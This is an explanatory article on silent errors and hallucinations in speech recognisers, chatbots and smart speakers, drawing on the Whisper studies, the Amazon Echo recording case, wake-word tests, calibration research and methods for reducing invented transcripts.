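# Hallucinations and silent errors in speech recognition, chatbots and navigation

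## What it means for a system not to notice its own error

A silent error is a wrong output that a system delivers without any warning or sign of doubt. Speech recognisers, chatbots and navigation apps all produce them. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had added "Thank you for watching!" to a sentence about Cinderella, though nobody in the recording had said it. ChatGPT gave a lawyer made-up court decisions. According to a lawsuit, Google Maps directed a driver over a bridge that had collapsed years earlier.

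In each case the output looked like a correct one. The extra sentence was spelled as correctly as the real ones around it, the invented decisions had names and citations, and the route was an ordinary line on a map.

People often say that a system did not notice its mistake. This description combines three separate questions: whether the output is wrong, whether any signal inside the system indicates uncertainty, and whether the system shows that uncertainty to the user. A system can fail in any of these respects.

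### Wrong output, internal doubt, visible doubt

To call an output wrong, someone has to check it against the ground truth, an independent record such as the audio, the law report or the road itself. Sometimes this check is easy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it), how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3.

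In other cases people disagree about which record counts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark that reply as an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might mark it correct. An error rate therefore means little unless it comes with a statement of which record the answers had to match.

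"Doubt" inside a system refers to something measurable. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one. If the probability is spread over several different answers, repeated runs will tend to disagree. But an answer can be false without this spread. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary wrong answers, which change with the random seed, from consistently wrong ones that a model learned from erroneous training data, such as a common misconception. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it on every run, in which case checking for disagreement between runs will miss the error.

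The team behind the letter-counting test also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of its members, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The variation is good evidence that the model had no stable answer, but a user who asked only once would have seen a single, well-formed date and no sign that the answer varied.

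Whisper has internal heuristics that help to avoid failures, but it still invents text, according to *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a transcript, carry information that separates hallucinations from other output. The built-in checks therefore miss errors that leave traces elsewhere in the system, and those traces don't appear in the transcript.

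### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Confidence is the probability, stated or internal, that a system assigns to its output being right. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%.

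Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and attaches 80% confidence to each. If it is calibrated, about eight answers should be right. Someone checks and finds that only five are, so a user who had allowed for two errors got five. With accuracy at 50%, the chatbot looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Ten answers are weak evidence. If each had an independent 80% chance of being right, five or fewer would be right about 3% of the time, so bad luck is possible. If only fifty out of a hundred were right, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

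Now suppose the chatbot had given the same ten answers with 50% confidence in each. It would have been calibrated, but the same five answers would still have been wrong. Users can tell from well-calibrated confidence how many errors to expect, but not which answers are wrong, at least when every answer has the same confidence. Further training can also make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers) and less so afterwards.

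Picking out individual errors requires a detector, which flags some outputs as suspect. Suppose five of ten answers are wrong, and the detector flags four answers, three of which are wrong. The two wrong answers it doesn't flag are misses, and the one right answer it flags is a false alarm. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but adds false alarms.

It also matters which errors a detector catches. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. It found that the detectors flagged confident false responses less often than responses that already warned the reader by openly expressing uncertainty.

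Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the difference it makes in two sets of results on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model gave slightly more right answers than the newer one, but nearly three times as many wrong ones. The newer model abstained more often, but the answers it did give were still unreliable, since more of them were wrong than right.

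The remaining possibility is an independent check from outside the system, meaning one that does not fail for the same reason as the output it checks. Running the same model again can expose an arbitrary answer, because the second answer will probably differ, but it does not help against a misconception in the training data, which shapes both runs. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, describes a related danger on a larger scale, in which many organisations rely on the same model and become more exposed to failures that affect them all at once.

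### Why ordinary monitoring shows nothing

When a system crashes, the screen freezes or an error message appears, and the user knows to try again or go elsewhere. The operator usually finds out too, because companies that run large online services monitor them continuously. But when an error is silent, the user has an answer and no reason to complain, and the operator's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

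Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of advice from the company's reliability engineers, recommends four measurements above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the service is to full capacity. None of these reveals the error when a chatbot invents a birthday. The request counts as normal traffic, producing the wrong date takes about as long as producing the correct one, and the load on the machines is the same. The server has worked as designed, so it sends its reply with HTTP status code 200, which means success, instead of 500, which would mean that the server had failed.

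Google's engineers count a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and they warn that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Such a test sends the system a request, as a user would, and checks the response. This works well when the engineers know what the correct response is. For a chatbot, they can prepare questions with known answers, such as Einstein's birthday, but Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that people mention often. The problem is obscure facts. Nobody is likely to have written a test for the particular one a user asks about, so a chatbot could pass its tests while giving users false answers.

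Flagging everything does not solve the problem either. Google warns that when alerts come too often, engineers start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. The team behind Bigtable, one of the company's storage systems, once received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. A notice under every chatbot answer saying that it may contain mistakes has much the same weakness. Treated as an error detector, the notice misses no errors but raises a false alarm on every correct answer.

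### The dispute over "hallucination"

"Hallucination", the usual word for invented output, originally had a more positive meaning. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use to computer vision in 2000, where to hallucinate meant to generate extra pixels that made a coarse image more useful. Researchers in machine translation then applied the word to fluent translations unrelated to the original sentence. In work on summaries, it came to mean any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. As language models became more capable, people began using it for fluent falsehoods in general. Maleki and colleagues gathered 333 definitions published up to October 2023 and found no agreement among them.

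Critics of the word "hallucination" object mainly that it suggests a mind that perceives. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, warns that the metaphor will mislead policymakers and the public into thinking that these systems misdescribe something they "see". Sherwood (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, passed on to a mailing list for safety engineers the complaint that the word gives the impression of "a mind in the matrices". Psychiatrists also worry about the word's effect on patients. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, argue that it can stigmatise people who actually hallucinate, and they propose "AI misinformation"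 instead.

These objections are fair, but the alternatives have problems too. Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false memories without intent to deceive, as does NIST. Because the term is clinical, the link to mental illness remains. Worse, researchers use it in two conflicting senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for arbitrary answers, as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording or change of settings corrects, so a single right answer rules the label out.

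"Bullshit", meaning text produced without concern for its truth, has a different drawback, which is that it doesn't distinguish false answers from correct ones. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the same three philosophers say that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true, and that may be right about how the program works. Mills and Angell suggest "AI mirage", as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. This term correctly places the illusion with the user, but it doesn't name the false output itself.

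So there is a case for keeping the familiar word and giving it a fixed, modest meaning. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the input, presented as if it were sound. This definition implies nothing about perception or experience. The last clause excludes a reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July", which may be wrong but gives the reader a reason to check. Kim and colleagues also argue for separating hallucination from expressed uncertainty. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 wanted this separation, but only four said that their own work had made it.

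Hallucinations and silent errors overlap but are not the same. Whisper's "Thank you for watching!" is both. A map that still shows a collapsed bridge is a silent error, but the system need not have made anything up, because the bridge once existed and the record is out of date.

### What to ask about each case

The same questions apply to a transcript, a court filing and a route. What went wrong inside the system? What part of the system, or what independent check, could have detected the error? Who eventually found it, how late, and what harm had it caused by then?

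When asked for Kalai's birthday, the model gave a plausible date, though its answers suggest it had no reliable one. Asking again was enough to expose the problem. Kalai was one of the people running the test, so he could recognise the error immediately and it did no harm. A stranger filling in a form would probably have copied down the first date without checking it.

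## A smart speaker that misheard a command and its confirmation

In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Amazon Echo had recorded a couple in Portland, Oregon, and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The Echo is a speaker with microphones that people operate by talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The couple had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security. The employee phoned and told them to unplug the devices, saying that they were being hacked. The husband didn't believe him until the employee mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

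Amazon's engineers went through the logs and found no hacker. The company told KIRO 7 that the Echo had activated because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa". It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It then matched more of the talk to a name in the contact list and asked whether that name was right. It interpreted something in the conversation as "right" and sent the message.

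The wife, who gave only her first name, Danielle, said the device gave no audible warning before it sent the recording. Amazon says the device asked two questions aloud. Both accounts could be true if the volume was low or the couple were talking over it. They found out only because the recipient called. This may not have been the first such case. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* mentions a man in North Carolina who said a year earlier that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

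### From sound to action

An Echo uses a small program, the wake-word detector, to look for one chosen word, such as "Alexa", in a short stretch of sound that the device continuously overwrites. Amazon (2018) described what happens next in its reply to two US senators, Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, who had written to the company about the Portland case. When the detector finds a match, a blue light comes on and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers. A more powerful program there checks for the wake word again and closes the stream if it cannot confirm the word. Otherwise, a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, and another program identifies the request in it. Before an important action, such as sending a message, Alexa asks the customer to confirm.

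The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the device compares with a threshold. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it activated at scores above 0.57. The device logged scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses, without turning on the light or uploading anything. While it was playing music or in a call, the threshold fell to 0.43, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a similar arrangement, with a flexible main threshold and a lower one that marks possible missed commands.

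No threshold removes both kinds of error. Suppose five people say "Alexa" and the detector scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, while two similar-sounding phrases score 0.65 and 0.45. With the threshold at 0.57, the device misses one real call and activates once by accident. At 0.43 it misses no calls but activates twice by accident. At 0.68 it never activates by accident, but two people have to repeat themselves. The manufacturer has to decide which error is worse, and customers will notice much sooner when a speaker fails to respond than when it briefly streams a conversation.

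Later stages can correct some of the detector's errors. Apple uses one program to check the trigger phrase and who spoke it, and another to analyse the whole utterance for signs that the person was not addressing Siri. Amazon likewise wrote in its letter that its service is designed to stop processing speech that isn't meant for Alexa. That safeguard evidently failed during the Portland conversation about floors.

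### Why the confirmation failed

Amazon credits confirmation with making such events rare. In an example from its letter, Alexa sets a timer in a busy kitchen for 13 minutes instead of 30, and the customer hears the wrong number in the reply and repeats the request. This works because the customer has asked for something and is waiting for an answer. The people in Portland had not asked Alexa for anything, so they weren't listening for a question from it.

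The answer also had to pass through the same microphones and recogniser as the command. The system had already misinterpreted the conversation three times, and the conversation was still going on. The confirmation was therefore not an independent check, just as it isn't when a lawyer asks a chatbot whether the citations it has just supplied are real. Accepting "right" as the confirmation probably also made an error more likely, since people often say it to each other.

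Suppose that at each of the four steps (wake word, request, name, confirmation) the system has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking background talk for the words it needs. If the errors are independent, the chance of making all four is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose the errors cluster. In 1 of every 100 stretches of conversation, conditions are bad, perhaps because people are talking fast and close to the device, and each step goes wrong half the time. In the other 99, each step goes wrong only about 0.5% of the time, so the average for each step is still about 1 in 100. But in a bad stretch the chance of four errors is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 16, so the overall chance is about 1 in 1,600. The full chain is now more than 60,000 times as likely, although no step has become less accurate on average.

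The real chance must have been far lower than in this invented example. Amazon told the senators that customers talked to Alexa billions of times a month, that events like the one in Portland were "exceedingly rare", and that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. The small number of complaints is decent evidence, because recipients are unlikely to overlook a recording of someone's living room. Still, it includes only people who found out and complained to Amazon. The billions of requests are also the wrong comparison, because a chain of errors like this starts with an accidental activation, and Amazon did not say how many of those there were.

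According to GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*, the senators had a different worry, that the device had "performed precisely how it was designed". Their worry was reasonable, since Amazon's account doesn't describe any component breaking down. A better design would take the confirmation through a channel that background talk can't trigger, such as a tap on a phone or a press of the button that some Echo devices already have. But people buy these speakers to use them hands-free, and Schönherr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users gave the loss of hands-free operation as one reason for not using the mute button.

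### How often speakers activate by accident

Schönherr and colleagues, most of them at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, also measured the first step in this kind of error, when a speaker wakes though nobody has said its wake word. They put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each device's indicator light. Then they played 24-hour samples of television series, news broadcasts and speech recordings, each sample twice, and logged every time a light came on. They replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm it. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related one.

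These are the counts for the English-language devices over twelve such samples:

| Wake word | Accidental activations |
|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 197 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 99 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 77 |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 57 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 8 |

For "Alexa", that is about eight triggers per day of continuous sound. Most of the triggers were similar-sounding phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri", though a car horn in *The Simpsons* also activated Alexa. On the Amazon and Google devices, about three-quarters of the triggers worked again in at least four of the ten replays, so these were mostly errors that the detector would repeat in the same circumstances.

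The study also shows that a second check can share many of the first check's errors. Depending on the wake word, the more powerful program on the company's servers also accepted about half of the accidental triggers. If its errors had been independent of the device's, it should have rejected nearly all of these triggers, because it would seldom mistake a random snippet of speech for the wake word. But if one detector mistakes a phrase for "Alexa", another is likely to do the same. Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of the 197 Cortana triggers, perhaps partly because the detector on the device had accepted sounds that were not very similar to the wake word.

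The numbers come from tests of 2020 software in one room, with recorded sound instead of live conversation, so they don't measure how often a speaker in a present-day home activates by accident. The Echo and nearly all the other devices sent audio only while their lights were on, though Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload near misses with its light off. The error therefore usually leaves a visible sign, but the light looks the same for correct and accidental activations, and someone has to be looking to notice it.

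Customers can also check for errors afterwards. In a second letter to Senator Coons, Amazon (2019) pointed to Voice History, a feature that plays back the audio the device sent and shows Alexa's transcript of it. Most of the systems in these cases don't let users compare the input and output this way. However, the feature is of little use to customers who don't know there is anything to look up.

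### The settlements with Apple and Google

Accidental activations have since cost two companies a lot of money. In September 2025 a federal judge in California gave final approval to a $95 million settlement with Apple, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that Siri activated without their intent and that Apple shared their private conversations with third parties. Claimants could receive up to $20 per device for at most five devices, and Apple agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025).

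Google's case took longer, and a court in the same district approved a $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026. The case concerned "false accepts", the industry's term for activations without the wake phrase. National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT'LL BE 68 MILLION!* (2026) gives estimated payments of $18 to $56 for people who bought a Google device and $2 to $10 for people whose conversations Google Assistant accidentally recorded or whose recordings went to outside reviewers. About 1.49 million people had filed claims by the end of September.

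That figure is not a count of accidental recordings, because buyers could file a claim without having experienced one. The settlements also don't establish fault. Both companies deny wrongdoing, as Thubron notes in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*.

### When the recogniser gets the words wrong

Once a speaker is active, everything depends on the recogniser. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a correct one made by a person:

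WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "send the message to Anna tonight" and the machine writes "send a message to Hannah". It has replaced two words and left out one, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%. Every word has the same weight, so writing "Hannah" for "Anna", which sends the message to the wrong person, counts no more than the harmless change from "the" to "a". The added words include those in sentences that Whisper adds where nobody spoke.

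The error rate can differ greatly between groups of speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white, and all five recognisers showed a substantial gap. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the acoustic models, the parts that match sounds to speech, and recommended more diverse training data.

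Average error rates can hide the worst transcripts. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples, which averaged 15 seconds, but in fewer than 2% of the white speakers' samples. Recognisers have changed a lot since 2020, and the study used interviews rather than smart-speaker commands. But if a similar gap exists in voice assistants, spoken confirmation protects some customers less than others, because the recogniser can also get their "no" wrong.

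### Assistants built on language models

On most mobile devices, Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini, which runs on a language model. Some newer voice systems are "full-duplex", which means they can listen while they talk, and they have to work out from the sound alone whether someone is addressing them. The published tests start with the conversation already open, so they measure only what happens after the wake word.

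Background talk still causes errors at that stage. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) reports that one such system, though designed to ignore this speech, responded wrongly in 17% of cases when the user was talking to somebody else and in 10% when other people were speaking in the background. These are the developers' own results.

An assistant can also make the opposite error and keep talking when a user interrupts to stop it from sending the wrong message. When users interrupted early versions of three voice models in the tests for *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime responded 78% of the time, Google's Gemini 33% and Amazon's Nova Sonic 24%. In most of the remaining cases, Gemini and Nova Sonic continued with what they had been saying.

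Newer systems still have trouble turning speech into the right action. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice agents on hesitant, self-correcting speech and checked whether they chose the right tool and filled in the right details, the equivalent of picking the right contact. The best performer, GPT-Realtime, completed 60% of the tasks on the first attempt and scored 68% for accuracy on the details.

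Developers have made more progress on getting systems to show doubt. In *InteractionBench* (2026), testers inserted nonsense questions into long spoken conversations. Commercial systems from OpenAI and Google flagged 23 of 30, while openly available models flagged 4 of 30. An assistant that can tell when a request makes no sense has some chance of stopping a chain of errors like the one in Portland before it reaches the contact list.

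## Whisper: invented sentences in transcripts and medical notes

A participant in a research interview said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023, researchers ran the recording through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The transcript began with something close, "Take the bread and add butter", but then added a sentence nobody had said: "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When they ran the same recording again in May, the first sentence was the same, but a different invention followed it, an apparent instruction to take two or three sticks and "dip them both in the mixed egg wash".

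Whisper's extra sentences correspond to no speech, whereas the Echo in Portland misinterpreted words that people had said. Koenecke and colleagues collected cases of such invented text in the first large outside test of the program. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 speakers into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging 10 seconds. They found invented text in the transcripts of 187 segments, or 1.4%.

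### Comparing two runs of the same audio

AphasiaBank includes human transcripts, which gave the researchers a ground truth. Simply comparing these with Whisper's transcripts would have turned up thousands of harmless differences, such as "take" for "pick", so the researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice. A program picked out the segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more words than the human transcriber. People then reviewed these segments.

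This method exposes text that changes from run to run but misses errors that repeat, as does asking a chatbot for somebody's birthday three times. Both runs turned "peanut butter" into "add butter", so comparing them would not reveal the error. The comparison also missed any invented sentence that was identical in April and May.

The researchers also left out text in foreign languages, although they found repetitive Chinese, ending in "thanks for watching", in the transcript of an English speaker. The 1.4% is therefore a lower bound for this sample, but not for Whisper in general, because about 40% of the segments came from people with aphasia and OpenAI has since changed the program.

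### Rates, harms and other companies' services

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education (1.8% versus 1.2%).

The researchers suspected that pauses were responsible. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, however, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others: 42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the gap between the groups, but these figures don't suggest that they explain all of it. Segments with more spoken words were also more likely to contain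 invented text.

The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and "false authority", such as the language of YouTubers or links to websites, in 8%. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. But the researchers also counted "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella as harmful, under false authority. The study did not trace any transcript to an actual injury, so the 38% is best read as the share of inventions that could do damage in the wrong setting.

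The researchers also tried the 187 segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison favoured the competitors, because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures and another service might have failed on different ones.

In December 2023, Whisper still invented text in 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. An unchanged program would most likely have done so in well over a hundred, since 125 of the segments had contained inventions in both earlier runs, though some of the improvement could have been luck because the output varies so much. The researchers credit the improvement to an update OpenAI made in late November. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, they found one invention that neither earlier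 run had produced.

### Why a pause can turn into a sentence

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how OpenAI built Whisper. One half of the program, the encoder, converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a set of numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The developers call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", because it computes the probability of each token from both the sound and the text so far:

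P(transcript | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and so on. While someone is speaking clearly, the sound largely determines the next token. During a pause, the sound doesn't favour any particular word, so the preceding text and the patterns from training have more influence. The right choice is to end the transcript, but after a sentence about bread and butter, another line of a recipe is also likely. The decoder can also use text from the previous 30 seconds, which helps with ambiguous words but can let an invented sentence influence what comes next.

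OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, and some of the text did not match the audio. During development, the models often added speakers' names, nearly always wrong ones, because many training transcripts included names that the audio seldom revealed. The developers fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without names, but phrases from the end of videos remained.

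In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, researchers at AGH University of Krakow gave 301,317 recordings without any speech to Whisper's large-v3 version, which wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these hallucinations. Others credited the subtitles to the Amara.org community.

The same team also tested pauses directly by adding noises before the speech, after it or on both sides in 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. With one-second noises, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a repeating loop or a known stock phrase. This rose to 12% with ten-second noises, 28% with twenty and 45% with thirty. Because the speech itself stayed the same, this is better evidence about pauses than a comparison between speakers who differ in other ways. However, most of the errors were loops, which are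 easier to spot than an invented sentence.

Other recognisers can invent text too. The linguistics blog Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* argues that the risk is higher in any system that goes directly from sound to letters without a dictionary or similar constraint. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, played 8,732 clips of city noise to Whisper large-v3 and to Conformer-CTC, a recogniser whose output depends much less on the words it has already produced. Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.5%, so Whisper's design seems to make the problem much worse. The near-100% rate is less alarming than it sounds, because for 55% of the clips Whisper wrote only the word "so". About 8.5% of its inventions were longer than five tokens.

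### What the built-in checks miss

Whisper computes three numbers that could help detect invented text. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for developers, gives their values for an ordinary sentence about a beach. The thresholds in the table are the program's defaults.

| Check | What it measures | Suspicious if | Beach sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-speech probability | How likely it is that nobody is speaking | above 0.6 | 0.01 |
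| Average log-probability | How probable the chosen tokens were | below −1 | −0.29 |
| Compression ratio | How repetitive the text is | above 2.4 | 1.24 |

The second number is the average of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. The third works because repetitive text compresses into much less space, so a loop gets a high ratio.

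None of these checks independently compares the text with the audio. The no-speech probability comes from the same decoder that writes the transcript. Radford and colleagues found that it couldn't reliably identify silence by itself, so they combined it with the log-probability. According to code documentation hosted by Mintlify, Whisper treats a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. OpenAI's *Bugfix*, a later correction to the code, confirms that failing the compression check doesn't count towards treating a segment as silent.

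Suppose Whisper writes "Thank you for watching" during a pause and gives each of the four words a probability of 60%. The average log-probability is ln 0.6, or −0.51, which is high enough to pass the log-probability check. Language models give fluent stock phrases like this one a high probability. The phrase also passes the compression check because it doesn't repeat itself. Even if the no-speech probability is 0.9, the text stays in the transcript, because Whisper treats a segment as silence only if the average log-probability is also low.

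Averaging can hide less fluent inventions. Suppose a segment contains 20 tokens of real speech with a log-probability of −0.1 each, followed by 10 invented tokens at −1.5 each. The invented tokens would fail on their own, but the segment passes because its average is (20 × −0.1 + 10 × −1.5) / 30, or about −0.57.

When a segment fails, Whisper tries again with more randomness. It starts at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable text, and goes up in steps of 0.2 to 1.0. If no attempt passes, it keeps the last one. GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR* quotes Whisper's developers as saying that text from these later attempts is less likely to be a loop but also less likely to be correct. The transcript doesn't show that this has happened.

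The developers also said that Whisper's output varies between runs because of these retries. If so, the comparison of two runs behind the 1.4% figure will mainly have found inventions that had already failed a check. A fluent invention that passes the checks at temperature 0 will probably come out the same both times, and the comparison will miss it. Nobody knows how many of these Whisper produced from the AphasiaBank recordings, but the stock phrases in the Krakow tests, which the team ran at temperature 0, show that they exist.

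Developers who use Whisper through OpenAI can get the three numbers by requesting a detailed format, but the plain transcript doesn't include them. On its reference page, OpenAI also tells developers to consider a segment silent if its no-speech probability is above 1.0 and its log-probability is below −1. No probability can be above 1, so a developer who copied this rule would never flag silence. The 1.0 is presumably a mistake, since the paper and the code both use 0.6.

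For its newer gpt-4o-transcribe models, OpenAI instead offers the log-probability of each token, which avoids the averaging problem. But in the company's own example, the first word of "Hey, my knee is hurting" has a probability of only about 35%, so a detector that flagged every improbable word would raise a false alarm. The page does not list how often these models invent text.

### Removing silence and other fixes

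The simplest fix is to remove the silence before Whisper receives the audio. A separate program, called a voice activity detector, marks the parts that contain speech and discards the rest. In a final test on speech with added noise, the Krakow team compared several methods:

| Method | Transcripts with loops or stock phrases | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own option for skipping silence | 14.6% | 39.8% |
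| WebRTC voice detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases afterwards | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero plus deletion | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. The zeros for deletion were almost inevitable, because the team counted a transcript as faulty if it contained a loop or a phrase from their list, and the method deletes loops and the phrases on that list. The word error rate is a fairer measure, and the Silero detector by itself did better on it than deletion.

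Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that a list of phrases to delete from transcripts did little when tested on noises other than those used to compile it. On city noise, it reduced the share of clips with invented text only from 76.1% to 75.4%. Such a list also can't include common phrases such as "thank you" without deleting them where people really said them.

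Their own method changes the numbers inside the decoder. They gave Whisper many noises, compared its activations when it invented text with those when it correctly wrote nothing, and looked for the directions in which the two groups differed most. While Whisper is running, the method removes the part of each activation that lies along those directions. With a single direction b, of length 1, the formula is:

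h′ = h − α(h · b)b

Here h is the list of numbers inside the decoder, and α sets how much to remove. If h is (3, 4), b is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). The lists in large-v3 are far longer, and the researchers removed four directions at once. Removing them makes Whisper assign a higher no-speech probability to noise. A "gated" variant applies the change only if the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05, so that it doesn't affect most clear speech.

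These are the results for large-v3. The first column is the average over three collections of noise, and the other two are for clear readings from audiobooks.

| Method | Noises with invented text | Real speech rejected | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with its no-speech check | 47.2% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| External voice detector | 5.2% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
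| Projection on all audio | 0.85% | 10.5% | 13.0% |

For most users, the external detector looks like a better choice than Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method, although they count it as an advantage that their method doesn't need one. The detector let through only slightly more inventions, rejected none of the readings and left fewer errors in the words. It is also closer to an independent check, because it doesn't use the decoder that writes the text. However, the researchers suggest keeping rejected segments for a person to review, which would make their method's false alarms less harmful.

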